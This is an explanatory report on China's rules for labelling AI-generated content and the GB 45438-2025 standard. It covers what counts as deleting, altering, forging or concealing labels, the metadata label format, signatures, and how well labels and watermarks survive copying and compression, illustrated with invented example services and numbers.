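# Tampering with AI-generated content labels under China's labelling rules and GB 45438-2025

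## What the rules require and what counts as tampering

Since 1 September 2025, services that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to label what their systems produce. Some labels are notices that people can see or hear, and others are stored in the file's data for software to read. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, and these four acts count as tampering. To judge whether someone has tampered with a label, one must first know which label the rules required and who had to add it.

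The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Measures) set out the duties, and a national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released a draft of the Measures in September 2024 and took comments until 14 October, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024). The CAC issued the final text jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Radio and Television Administration. Their notice, titled *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in one English translation, is dated 7 March 2025 and went online on 14 March.

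The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), on 28 February. It took effect on the same day as the Measures. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), names TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, among the bodies that finalised the standard.

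The prefix "GB" stands for *guobiao*, or national standard, and marks the standard as mandatory, while recommended standards carry "GB/T". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes mandatory standards as having close to the authority of law. Article 11 of the Measures also obliges service providers to follow mandatory national standards when they label, so a provider whose notice is too small breaks both the standard and the Measures. Non-binding practice guides add technical detail. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counted seven of them in Huanqiu's *以内容标识化解治理困境,筑牢"人工智能+"行动安全底座*, an expert commentary from September 2025.

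### The 2022 rules underneath

China's labelling duties predate the Measures. The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), traces them to 2019 provisions on online audio and video. The Measures build most directly on the Deep Synthesis Provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*), which the CAC and two ministries issued in November 2022 and which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" was the regulators' term for using algorithms to generate or edit text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes.

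Three of its articles set out the labelling rules. Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark that does not interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires them to add a prominent notice where a service might confuse or mislead the public. The services it lists are chat and writing tools that imitate a person, voice cloning, face generation and face swapping, immersive scenes, and any other service that generates content or significantly changes it. Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or conceal the technical mark or the notice "by technical means".

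The Measures are based on these articles and do not replace them. The CAC's official Q&A, which appears in full in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, describes the Measures as a "normative document" that refines the earlier labelling requirements. The 2022 Provisions remain in force, and their Article 18 is worded differently from the newer ban on tampering.

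### Explicit and implicit labels

An explicit label is a notice in text, sound or graphics that users can clearly perceive, such as the words "AI生成" ("AI generated") in the lower right corner of a picture. An implicit label is a mark that a provider or platform adds to the file's data by technical measures and that users do not readily notice. For example, an entry in a picture's metadata (descriptive data stored in the file) can record which service made the picture and the number the service assigned to it.

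Article 4 of the Measures requires an explicit label only where a service falls under the first paragraph of Article 17 of the 2022 Provisions, which covers services that may confuse the public. The implicit label has no such condition. OCPL notes that the rules never clearly define what counts as confusing. The category looks wide in practice, because an annex to the standard lists text-to-image, music and text-to-video tools among the typical cases, though the annex is informative, so its examples are only illustrative.

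A digital watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or words themselves, is also an implicit label. Article 5 encourages watermarks but does not require them, so a missing watermark is not evidence of a breach. The CAC explained that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden marks in text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

### Who owes what

In *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, the law firm Bird & Bird identifies four parties with duties under the rules. Their main obligations are as follows, according to the translation in AGORA, a database of AI law (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025).

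| Party | Main duties | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Generation provider | Add explicit labels where the public may be confused, and keep them in files that users download, copy or export; write an implicit label into the file metadata; explain the labelling in the user agreement | 4, 5, 8 |
| Platform | Check the metadata of uploads; place a notice beside AI content; add its own details to the metadata; give users a labelling function and remind them to declare | 6 |
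| App store | Ask developers whether their app generates AI content; if so, check their labelling materials | 7 |
| User | Declare AI content when publishing it, and label it with the platform's function | 10, first paragraph |

A generation provider can be an organisation or an individual, including one that offers its service to the public through a programming interface. Platforms check for AI content and sort it into three groups, which Inside Privacy (2025), the law firm Covington's blog, calls confirmed, possible and suspected. The app store's duty applies when an app is first listed, but Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had also begun to recheck apps already in their stores.

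One company can fill several of these roles. ByteDance runs both the chatbot Doubao and the video platform Douyin, so it may have to add both a provider's label and a platform's notice to the same clip. A Chinese law article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, lists such overlap between duty-holders and uneven standards of performance as drafting faults in the Measures.

### The four acts in Article 10

The second paragraph of Article 10 bans tampering. The ban applies to "any organization or individual", so it covers someone who only reposts a video and has never used an AI tool. It protects the explicit and implicit labels that the Measures provide for, including the notices that platforms add. The examples below are invented.

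Deleting a label (删除) means removing it, as when a restaurant owner erases "AI generated" from a picture of a dish and posts the picture as a photograph. Clearing the metadata so that the platform won't recognise the picture as AI-generated is also deletion.

Altering (篡改) a label means changing its content while leaving it in place. For example, a marketing agency might make a fake customer video and change the provider's name in the implicit label, so that the video appears to come from a service the agency never used. Some English translations render 篡改 as "tamper with", which is confusing if "tampering" is also used for all four acts.

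Forging (伪造) means making a false label. For example, a landlord might put "AI generated" on a tenant's genuine video of a flooded stairwell so that viewers dismiss it. A forged label can therefore make real content pass for synthetic, whereas most discussion of labels concerns synthetic content that passes for real. The 2022 ban did not mention forgery.

A person can also conceal (隐匿) a label without altering it. For example, if a seller places a price sticker over the notice for the whole length of a product clip, the notice is still in the video but buyers can't read it.

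Article 10 contains two further bans. One forbids anyone to provide tools or services for others to carry out these malicious acts. A trader who strips the labels from clients' AI videos for a fee, knowing that the clients will present them as real footage, clearly breaks this ban. Ordinary photo-editing software can crop out a notice, but it probably falls outside the ban, which covers tools supplied for the malicious acts, because it has many other uses. OCPL found open-source programs on GitHub and paid services on the shopping site Taobao that remove visible AI marks. These are harder to classify because some of their customers may have honest reasons, and the Measures do not specify whether the supplier has to know what a customer intends.

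The other ban forbids harming people's lawful rights and interests through improper labelling. This clause requires improper means and harm, but does not use the word "malicious". If a competitor marks an illustrator's hand-drawn work as AI-made and she loses a commission as a result, the competitor has both forged a label and harmed her through it. The clause could also cover a label that is accurate but misused, such as a true "AI generated" notice placed so that it seems to describe a rival's advertisement next to it.

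It is unsettled whether a platform's honest mistake counts as improper labelling. OCPL reports that digital artists keep finding their own work flagged as possibly containing AI, and that some have responded by livestreaming themselves drawing. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* criticises the Measures for having no rules on relief and calls for clear principles on how to handle wrong labels.

### What "malicious" leaves out

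The four acts are banned only when done "maliciously" (恶意), a word the Measures do not define. The CAC's question-and-answer sheet does not define it either, and its answer on Article 10 repeats the ban almost word for word. The nearest thing to a definition comes from Zhang Xiaowen (2026), who wrote in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn, that the labelling rules are aimed at malicious fabrication and infringement for profit, not at normal AI-assisted creation. The commentary gives some idea of how people close to the official line understand the purpose of the rules, but it is an opinion piece that no regulator or court has to follow.

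That leaves two plausible readings of malice. The narrow reading requires a harmful purpose, such as deceiving viewers or exploiting someone's face for money. Under the wide reading, a person acts maliciously if they know a label is required and remove it anyway, even if they only thought it looked ugly. Zhang's phrasing fits the narrow reading better, but an enforcement officer might well prefer the wide one because purpose is hard to prove.

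Accidental loss falls outside both and is very common. Taking a screenshot, converting a file to another format or re-exporting it from editing software can strip the metadata, as OCPL points out. People do all of these things daily without thinking about labels.

Whether cropping out the notice is malicious depends on the reason for it. The standard puts the notice at an edge or in a corner of an image, where an innocent crop is likely to cut. Cropping a picture square for a profile page and losing the notice is not malicious, but cutting off the same strip to sell the picture as a photograph is. The resulting files may be identical, so intent has to be judged from evidence about the person, such as what they told buyers or whether they did the same to many other pictures.

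An act that Article 10 does not cover may still breach Article 18 of the 2022 Provisions, which does not contain the word "malicious". For example, a designer who knowingly removes the metadata from an AI image to tidy the file could breach Article 18 even if, on the narrow reading, Article 10 does not apply. Article 18 is narrower in other respects. It does not cover forgery or the supply of tools, and it protects only the labels that providers add under Articles 16 and 17, not the notices that platforms add later. It probably does not cover a label lost by accident in a format conversion, since deleting something "by technical means" naturally implies intent, but it contains no express exception for accidents.

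Users who publish AI content must still declare it, even if the file has lost its label or been altered before they publish it.

### Content that never had a label

A label can be deleted, altered or concealed only if it exists. If content was never labelled, someone may have broken the rules, but not by any of those three acts. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted a video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025. The car was AI-generated, but nothing on the screen showed this, and old friends rang to ask for loans. Had Wang posted the video a month later without declaring it as AI-generated, he would have breached the first paragraph of Article 10, but he would not have tampered with a label. Likewise, if his tool had failed to add the required labels, its provider would have breached Articles 4 and 5 without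 tampering.

In everyday language, "hiding" AI content can mean failing to declare it. Zhang warns that creators who "maliciously hide" AI content face takedowns, reduced reach or a closed account, referring to creators who do not tick the platform's AI box. Article 10 uses a different verb and forbids concealing a label, not the origin of the content. The distinction determines which paragraph applies and whether anyone has to prove malice, because a breach of the duty to declare does not require it.

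### Lawful copies without a visible notice

Under Article 9, a user may ask a generation provider for a copy without an explicit label, for example because a large notice would spoil a piece of digital art. The provider may refuse. If it agrees, the user agreement must make clear the user's labelling obligations and responsibility for how the content is used, and the provider must keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. According to the CAC's question-and-answer sheet, the user must then declare the content and add an explicit label before publishing it.

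Providers use this freedom in different ways. OCPL describes three ByteDance services. Dramart, which is for short AI videos, offers an unmarked copy with an explanation of the rules. Dreamina gives free users marked images and paying users unmarked ones. Seedance 2.0 serves overseas customers and need not follow the Chinese rules. It leaves the visible mark off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

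A missing visible notice does not prove tampering. The user may have obtained a copy without one under Article 9, or the content may come from a foreign service or from a service that did not have to add an explicit label because it does not risk confusing the public.

Article 9 waives only the explicit label. The implicit label must stay in the metadata, so a Chinese provider's copy without an explicit label should still carry the provider's name or code and a content number. If it does, an investigator can ask the provider whether it supplied the copy that way, and to whom. After six months, however, the provider may delete the logs that record this.

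## Writing a label and making changes to it detectable

Suppose someone asks LanternPaint, an invented text-to-image service, for a picture of a lakeside teahouse, and it produces a 1920 × 1080 pixel JPEG. Before the user downloads it, LanternPaint must put an explicit label on the picture and an implicit label in the file. GB 45438-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets the rules for both.

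### The visible notice

The notice must contain "人工智能" ("artificial intelligence") or "AI", together with "生成" ("generated"), "合成" ("synthesised") or both. "AI生成" therefore qualifies, as does "人工智能生成合成", which the standard uses in its picture example. "AI" alone does not qualify, and neither does "AI创作" ("AI created"). On a literal reading, an English notice such as "AI generated" does not qualify either, because the standard gives the terms for "generated" and "synthesised" only in Chinese.

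LanternPaint must place the notice at an edge or in a corner of the picture, in characters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. The shortest side is 1080 pixels, so the characters must be at least 54 pixels high. The same minimum applies to a portrait version 1080 pixels wide and 1920 high. Because the rule sets a proportion, the notice is still large enough if a user shrinks the whole picture to half its size, which leaves 27-pixel characters on a 540-pixel side. The characters must also be legible. The clause on images does not mention colour, but pale characters on a pale sky would hardly count as legible.

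The rules differ for other kinds of content:

| Content | Form of the notice | Position | Size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in between | No minimum size; legible font and colour |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a Morse rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Speech at normal speed |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional later | 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |
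| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view; optional later | 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or other interface | Words, always on display | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | No minimum size; legible font and colour |

Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, explained the lighter rules for text and audio in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Long notices interrupt reading and listening more than they interrupt looking at a picture, so the drafters allowed a small "AI" mark on text, modelled on the "TM" beside a trademark. For audio, they allowed the rhythm "short long, short short", which is Morse code for the letters A and I. The rhythm suits short clips because saying the eight characters of "人工智能生成合成"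 takes three to four seconds at the standard's normal speaking rate of 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute.

A ten-minute video complies if a text notice appears in the opening frame and stays for two seconds. A viewer who joins halfway through may therefore see no notice, and someone who receives a clip from the middle won't see one either.

### The metadata string

LanternPaint's implicit label is a line of text in the file metadata. For the teahouse picture it could read as follows, with invented values:

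```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"LanternPaint","ProduceID":"LP-20261014-000731","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"LanternPaint","PropagateID":"LP-20261014-000731","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

`Label` records how certain it is that the content is AI-generated: "1" means it is, "2" means it may be, and "3" means it is suspected to be. LanternPaint writes "1" because it made the picture itself. Platforms use the other values when they have less evidence.

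`ContentProducer` holds the generation provider's name or code, and `ProduceID` holds the unique number the provider gives the picture. `ContentPropagator` and `PropagateID` hold the same details for the platform that spreads it. No platform has handled the teahouse picture yet, so LanternPaint repeats its own name and number in those two fields, as the standard provides for a first label.

`ReservedCode1` belongs to the provider and `ReservedCode2` to the platform. Each may use its field to protect the integrity of the content and the label, but this is optional, and LanternPaint has not done so here.

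The values should consist mainly of single-byte characters, which exclude Chinese characters, so a Chinese company may find a code more practical than its name. TC260 adopted coding rules for both providers and platforms on 14 March 2025, the day the Measures went online, according to the Digital Policy Alert database entry *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025).

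GB 45438-2025 specifies the string but not exactly where it goes in each type of file. Six more practice guides followed in August 2025. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) lists their subjects as metadata labels for text, images, audio and video, the protection of those labels, and a framework for detecting AI content. TC260 adopted the image guide on 28 August, four days before the labelling duties began, though companies had been able to read a draft since June.

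The image guide puts the string in XMP, a widely used metadata format, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). The XMP data sits in the APP1 segment of a JPEG and in an iTXt text block of a PNG. The guide also offers alternatives, including the EXIF "UserComment" field, which cameras and photo software use for remarks. A checking tool that reads only XMP would therefore miss some labels that follow the guide.

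Writing the label string takes no special access. In Alibaba Cloud's technical manual *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, the customer writes the fields and passes them to the video service as a parameter. Someone with an ordinary metadata editor could type the same text into a file, so the unprotected teahouse label doesn't prove that LanternPaint wrote it.

### Hashes and signatures

Protection usually starts with a hash, a short string that a public function computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Suppose LanternPaint hashes the other fields of its label, gets a value beginning 7c19, and stores it in `ReservedCode1`. A rival then replaces "LanternPaint" with "MapleStudio", the name of another invented service. A platform that recomputes the hash gets a value beginning b402, which doesn't match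 the stored value, so it can tell that the label has changed.

But the rival can run the same public function on the altered fields, get b402 too, and write it over 7c19, so the platform's check succeeds. A plain hash inside the label catches accidents and careless edits, but it does not stop anyone who understands how the label works. LanternPaint could keep a second copy of the hash in its own records, where the rival can't change it, but a platform would then have to ask LanternPaint about every picture.

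A digital signature removes the need to ask. LanternPaint creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. It hashes the fields and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key. The rival can still change the name and recompute the hash, but cannot produce a signature that passes the check without the private key.

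The check works only if the platform knows which public key belongs to LanternPaint. Otherwise the rival could sign with a different key and pass it off as LanternPaint's. Certificates from a trusted authority are the usual remedy.

A larger gap is that the protection is optional. If MapleStudio does not sign its labels, the rival can put MapleStudio's name in the label and empty `ReservedCode1`, and the label will look like any other unsigned one. A missing signature is therefore suspicious only if the checker knows that the provider named in the label always signs.

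The standard's only example of protection, in Appendix F.4, does not clearly distinguish a hash from a signature. In the example, whose heading includes "digital signature", the provider uses a hash algorithm to sign the metadata and stores the result in `ReservedCode1`. The printed result is 40 hexadecimal characters, or 160 bits, which is the output length of SHA-1, an old hash function. Common signatures are longer. One made with SM2, a Chinese national algorithm, has 512 bits, or 128 hexadecimal characters.

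The length suggests a plain hash, but the characters could also be a keyed hash (which only someone with a secret key can compute), a reference to a signature in the provider's database, or filler. The example also does not require anyone to use SHA-1, because the appendix is only informative. An investigator who finds 40 such characters in a real label should ask the provider how it made them before treating them as proof of origin.

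TC260's guide to protecting metadata labels is more specific. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025) describes a structure called "SecurityData", which must include the type of protection and the version. Standard identifiers specify which algorithm the checker should run. Optional fields hold data that anyone can verify, such as a signature, and data that the public cannot verify. A keyed hash would fall into the second group because checking it requires the same secret key used to make it, so an outsider would have to rely on the provider's answer.

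### Which fields to sign

Signing the whole label looks like the safest choice, but it fails at the first upload. Suppose the user posts the teahouse on Riverbank, an invented platform. Riverbank has to add its own details, and because a file may hold only one metadata label, it edits the existing one:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"LanternPaint","ProduceID":"LP-20261014-000731","ReservedCode1":"(LanternPaint's signature)","ContentPropagator":"Riverbank","PropagateID":"RB-55820917","ReservedCode2":"(Riverbank's signature)"}}
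```

If LanternPaint had signed every field in its original label, the signature would cover "LanternPaint" as the value of `ContentPropagator`. Riverbank has since changed that value to "Riverbank", as the Measures require, so the signature check would fail. A lawful update would produce the same warning as a forgery, and checkers would soon learn to ignore it.

LanternPaint can avoid this by signing only the fields that platforms have no reason to change: `Label`, `ContentProducer` and `ProduceID`. It can safely leave out the two propagator fields, which at that stage only repeat its own name and number. Riverbank can protect its own entries with a signature in `ReservedCode2`. If that signature also covers LanternPaint's signature, nobody can move Riverbank's entries to another label unnoticed. The next platform will replace Riverbank's entries and signature but can leave LanternPaint's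 unchanged.

The signer and the checker must also agree on the exact characters to hash. Adding a space after a comma does not change what the label means, but it changes the hash, so the signature fails validation. A provider that invents its own method has to explain it to every platform, which is a good reason to follow the guide's procedure for computing and validating signatures.

### Copied and deleted labels

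A signature over those three fields is seriously flawed because it remains valid in any file. Someone could copy LanternPaint's complete label into a genuine photograph of a teahouse. The check would still succeed because the signed fields are unchanged, and the photograph would carry apparent proof that it is synthetic.

To prevent this, LanternPaint can bind the label to the picture by adding a hash of the image to the data it signs. The photograph has a different hash, so the copied label fails the check. The hash must cover only the image data, because the rest of the file includes the metadata that Riverbank will rewrite. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guide's annexes recommend which parts of a JPEG, PNG or other file to select.

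An exact hash stops matching if a platform's compression changes even one pixel of an upload. The guide therefore also provides for content fingerprints, which software computes from features that change little under compression. The checker accepts a close match. A check loose enough to tolerate compression may also miss a small edit, such as a new price on the teahouse's menu board.

To combine exact checking with compression, Riverbank could verify LanternPaint's hash when the picture arrives, compress the picture, and sign a new hash of the smaller version. Anyone who checks the picture later must trust that Riverbank verified the original.

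A signature in the metadata cannot reveal that someone has deleted the whole label, because the signature is deleted with it. The file then looks as if it never had a label. The same limit applies to the standard from C2PA, an industry coalition, which also relies on signed metadata. C2PA states that its design offers no protection against complete removal, and points developers to online stores of metadata and ways of finding the right entry from the content itself.

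*Content Credentials*, an information sheet that the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in January 2025, describes a version of signed metadata that adds a watermark in the media and a system for matching fingerprints. If the file loses its metadata, a checker can use either one to find the record.

### Why watermarks are optional

Chinese regulators knew that watermarks were stronger than metadata. Yu acknowledges that the industry widely regards watermarks as a robust form of implicit label, but argues that many small and medium-sized sites lack the technical capacity to handle them. After consulting companies, the drafters settled on visible notices plus metadata, which are easier to implement, and reserved two metadata fields for those able to add protection.

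Yu's argument is strongest for platforms. A small forum can use free software to read a line of text in an uploaded file's metadata, but to read watermarks it would need a matching detector for every provider's method, or a method that all providers share. The argument is weaker for large generation providers, which already run far more demanding software. The drafters could have required watermarks from these providers and let small platforms read only the metadata.

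The choice makes a picture harder to trace when its file loses its metadata. If LanternPaint had also put a watermark in the teahouse picture, its detector might still recognise a screenshot. Without a watermark, the screenshot has no implicit label, and an investigator has to look for other evidence of who made the picture.

By contrast, the EU's June 2026 code of practice asks participating AI providers to use both digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media.

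China may move in the same direction. Yu lists watermarking among the technical solutions that regulators intend to develop, along with ways for platforms to recognise one another's implicit labels and new guides for AI agents and virtual humans. The 2025 edition of the standard was still current in April 2026, when SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, listed it in *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026).

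### Why the label names only the latest platform

Suppose another user downloads the teahouse from Riverbank and posts it on Harbour, a second invented platform. Harbour puts its own name and number in the propagator fields, so Riverbank no longer appears in the label. Yu concedes that recording every platform would make content easier to trace, but the drafters rejected this option because it would raise platforms' transmission, storage and processing costs.

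He gives no figures, and the extra storage looks small for a picture. Riverbank's two entries take up about 60 bytes, while the picture probably takes up several hundred thousand. But a signature from each platform would add more, and every platform would need software to read and extend a list of unpredictable length. This extra processing is a better reason for the choice than storage.

The missing entry matters if the picture caused harm on Riverbank, for example because someone there passed it off as a photograph of a real teahouse and took bookings. An investigator who finds the copy on Harbour can see from the label that LanternPaint made it and Harbour spread it, but not that Riverbank was involved. To learn that, the investigator would have to get the uploader's identity from Harbour and then find out where that person got the file.

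## Checking uploaded content and how well labels survive

When someone uploads the teahouse picture to Riverbank, the invented platform has to decide what to tell its viewers. Article 6 of the Measures, in the translation from AGORA, ties the wording of the notice to the evidence that the platform finds:

| What Riverbank finds | Notice beside the picture | `Label` value |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata that identifies the picture as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
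| No implicit label, but the uploader declares AI content | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No implicit label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of generation | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

In all three cases, Riverbank must also add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. If it finds no evidence, it publishes the picture without a notice.

Losing the metadata therefore weakens the public notice, even though the picture is still AI-generated. If the uploader sends the file that LanternPaint supplied, viewers learn that the teahouse is AI-generated. If the uploader sends a screenshot and declares it as AI-generated, viewers learn only that it may be. If the uploader sends the screenshot without a declaration, viewers learn at most that it is suspected to be. Riverbank then records the weaker value in the new file, so the next platform can't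 tell from it that the label's value was once "1".

A visible label helps little. If the screenshot still shows "AI生成" in the corner, Article 6 treats those words as a trace for the platform to detect, so an undeclared upload gets the "suspected" notice even though the picture is visibly labelled as AI-generated. This caution makes some sense because anyone can type those words onto a photograph, although anyone can type a metadata label too.

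Article 6 does not clearly cover a file that arrives from another platform with the value "2". The file's metadata contains an implicit label but does not establish that the content is AI-generated, so the file does not fit neatly into any of the article's three situations. The cautious course is to repeat the "may be" label unless the new platform has better evidence. The article also sets no accuracy standard for detection and does not specify how hard a platform must look for traces of AI generation.

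### The compulsory choice for short videos

Because so much depends on the uploader when metadata is missing, the CAC has made it harder to publish a short video without answering the question. *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (Yang, 2026) reported the first announcement on 21 March. Twelve large companies tried out the system, and in May the CAC extended it to all platforms. Platforms had until the end of May to install the labelling functions and until December to clean up unlabelled videos, according to *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (MLex, 2026).

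An uploader must now choose from six options before publishing. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) lists them as fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, and "no label required". The last option is for videos of real life, and viewers do not see it. Platforms must also add or correct labels on older videos in batches, as China Daily's *短视频内容标注* (2026) explains.

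The options overlap, so someone who reposts an AI-generated advertisement could truthfully choose "reposted", "marketing" or "AI-generated". Choosing "reposted" would let them publish without telling viewers that the advertisement is AI-generated, but they would still have to make the declaration that Article 10 requires. A platform can avoid the problem by letting people select several options or by asking about AI separately.

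The new tag's wording also differs from that of Article 6, under which an uploader's declaration normally leads to a notice that a video "may be" AI-generated. The new tag says "contains AI-generated content". Neither Xinhua nor CCTV News (2026), in *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, explains how a platform should reconcile the two. A platform could show the tag and still record the value "2" in the metadata, since its only evidence is the uploader's declaration.

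CCTV's reporters tested the twelve pilot platforms in early June, after the deadline. Ten, including Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and Bilibili, required a choice from the six options. JD and Baidu's Baijiahao let the reporters publish with one click without showing the options. The test did not measure whether people answered honestly. According to the CAC's July notice, *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), major platforms corrected or added labels more than 1.275 million times in about two months, which suggests that many people did not answer correctly. That figure covers all six options, so it does not give an error rate for AI content.

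Zhang also states in the June commentary that an "AI generated" notice must appear within the first three seconds of a video and measure at least 5% of the frame's width. These requirements deserve caution because the figures do not appear in Xinhua's, China Daily's or CCTV's accounts of the CAC's order. CCTV describes the tags as small white text, which does not suggest such a large minimum.

The figures are similar to the video rules in GB 45438-2025, but not identical. A notice that first appears after 2.5 seconds would meet Zhang's timing but break the standard, which requires a notice in the opening frame.

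If Zhang means the height of the characters, the two size rules agree on a portrait video 1080 pixels wide, where both give 54 pixels. On a landscape video of 1920 × 1080 pixels, Zhang's rule gives 96 pixels, while the standard still gives 54 because it uses the shortest side. If Zhang instead means the width of the whole notice, "AI生成" could be 96 pixels wide with characters only about 32 pixels high, which is too small under the standard. Anyone who labels or checks a video should use the standard's figures.

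Zhang's date, 14 June, is also later than the deadline MLex reports. It may be when the remaining platforms caught up, but it can't be relied on as the date a platform's duty began.

### What survives ordinary handling

Article 6 gives the most weight to metadata, which is also the easiest label to lose. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it to a different platform stripped the metadata that many services use for labelling. Cropping also prevented labelling. Mantzarlis concluded that major platforms seemed to accept catching only a small share of AI content made elsewhere, and left users to disclose the rest.

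Those observations don't include a survival rate, and Mantzarlis names the C2PA and IPTC standards, not China's "AIGC" field. They are still relevant to the Chinese label, because it can be stored in the same XMP block as other metadata, and software that discards the block discards everything in it. The CAC's July notice gives the number of corrected labels, but not the number of AI videos that reached the platforms with a readable "AIGC" field.

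How each label is stored gives a fair idea of what to expect, though results vary with the software:

| Handling | Visible notice | Plain metadata | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the file | Survives | Survives | Survives and passes the check | Survives |
| Screenshot or screen recording | Survives if it is in view | Lost | Lost | May survive, but weaker |
| Recompression | Usually survives | Depends on the software | May survive, but an exact hash of the image no longer matches | Often survives if compression is moderate |
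| Cropping or trimming | Lost if it was in the part removed | Depends on the software | May survive, but an exact hash no longer matches | Depends on how much remains |
| Platform processing | Usually survives | Survives if the platform copies it to the new file | As for recompression | As for recompression |

When someone takes a screenshot, the phone or computer makes a new file from what is on the display. The new file keeps the picture and any words printed over it, but loses the original file's metadata and any signature in it.

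Recompressing a file can break a signature tied to its exact hash, even when the metadata stays in place. Whoever checks the file should therefore compare content fingerprints before treating a failed signature check as evidence of forgery.

Platforms can cause such losses themselves when they convert an upload into several sizes for different screens and connections, as video services commonly do. If Riverbank converts a video before checking for the implicit label, as Article 6 requires, it may destroy the label and then show viewers a weaker notice than the label would have required. It should read the metadata on arrival, keep the result, and write the label into each converted version. Chinese platforms have a reason to build that last step because they must add their own details to the metadata, but doing so cannot restore a label that the uploader's software has already dropped.

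Visible notices survive more kinds of handling, but their survival depends on which part of the content people keep. The platform's own notice is especially easy to lose because Riverbank displays it around the picture, so saving only the picture leaves it out.

### How to read a watermark's detection rate

A watermark is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot because it is in the picture itself. Mantzarlis gives Google's SynthID as an example. Li (2026) observes in *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* that regulators tend to combine watermarks with metadata. Of these two, China's rules require only metadata, so a checker cannot assume that a Chinese picture has a watermark.

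Test results for one watermark also cannot be applied to another, because the two systems may hide different signals. A detection rate for still pictures does not apply to video or speech. A useful result includes the medium, the kind and strength of the editing, the share of marked files that the detector found, and the share of unmarked files that it wrongly flagged. The last figure is essential because a detector could find every watermark by flagging every file.

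A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two rates are connected. Suppose LanternPaint hides a pattern of 100 ones and zeros in each picture, and its detector reports a watermark when at least 75 of them match. In an unmarked photograph the detector reads essentially random values, so about 50 match by chance. If each value is independent, fewer than one in a million unmarked photographs will reach 75 matches.

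Suppose compression damages the signal so that the detector reads each value correctly only 80% of the time. It will still find at least 75 matches in about 91% of marked pictures. If heavier compression lowers the accuracy to 70%, it will find that many in only about 16% of them. A modest loss of signal can therefore make a dependable watermark fail most of the time, and averaging detection rates over mild and severe editing would hide the drop.

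LanternPaint could lower the threshold to 65 matches. The detector would then find about 88% of the heavily compressed pictures, but it would also flag about 1,800 of every million unmarked ones. That many false matches may be tolerable if a person reviews each result, but much less so if Riverbank adds public notices automatically.

A developer's own evaluation is good evidence of how a system performs under the edits its engineers expected, but an independent test is more informative about edits they did not plan for. Results for ordinary compression, from either source, do not measure resistance to deliberate attack, which can damage a watermark more than everyday handling does.

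### Text is a separate case

A user who copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a Weibo post copies only the words, not the implicit label, which belongs to the file if there is one. The user may also leave out the visible notice, because it can appear at the start or end of the text, outside the selected part. The user can lose both labels without intending to. Unless the user declares that the paragraph is AI-generated, Weibo can only look for signs of this in the writing.

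Some systems hide a watermark in the choice of words. Roughly, when several words would do, the model more often chooses one from a secret set, and a detector with access to that set counts how many of its words appear in the text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary writing takes 50% of its words from the set and watermarked writing takes 60%. A watermarked text of 1,000 words would contain about 600 of them, far more than ordinary writing would plausibly contain by chance. A watermarked text of 50 words would contain about 30, but about one in ten ordinary texts of that length would contain at least as many.

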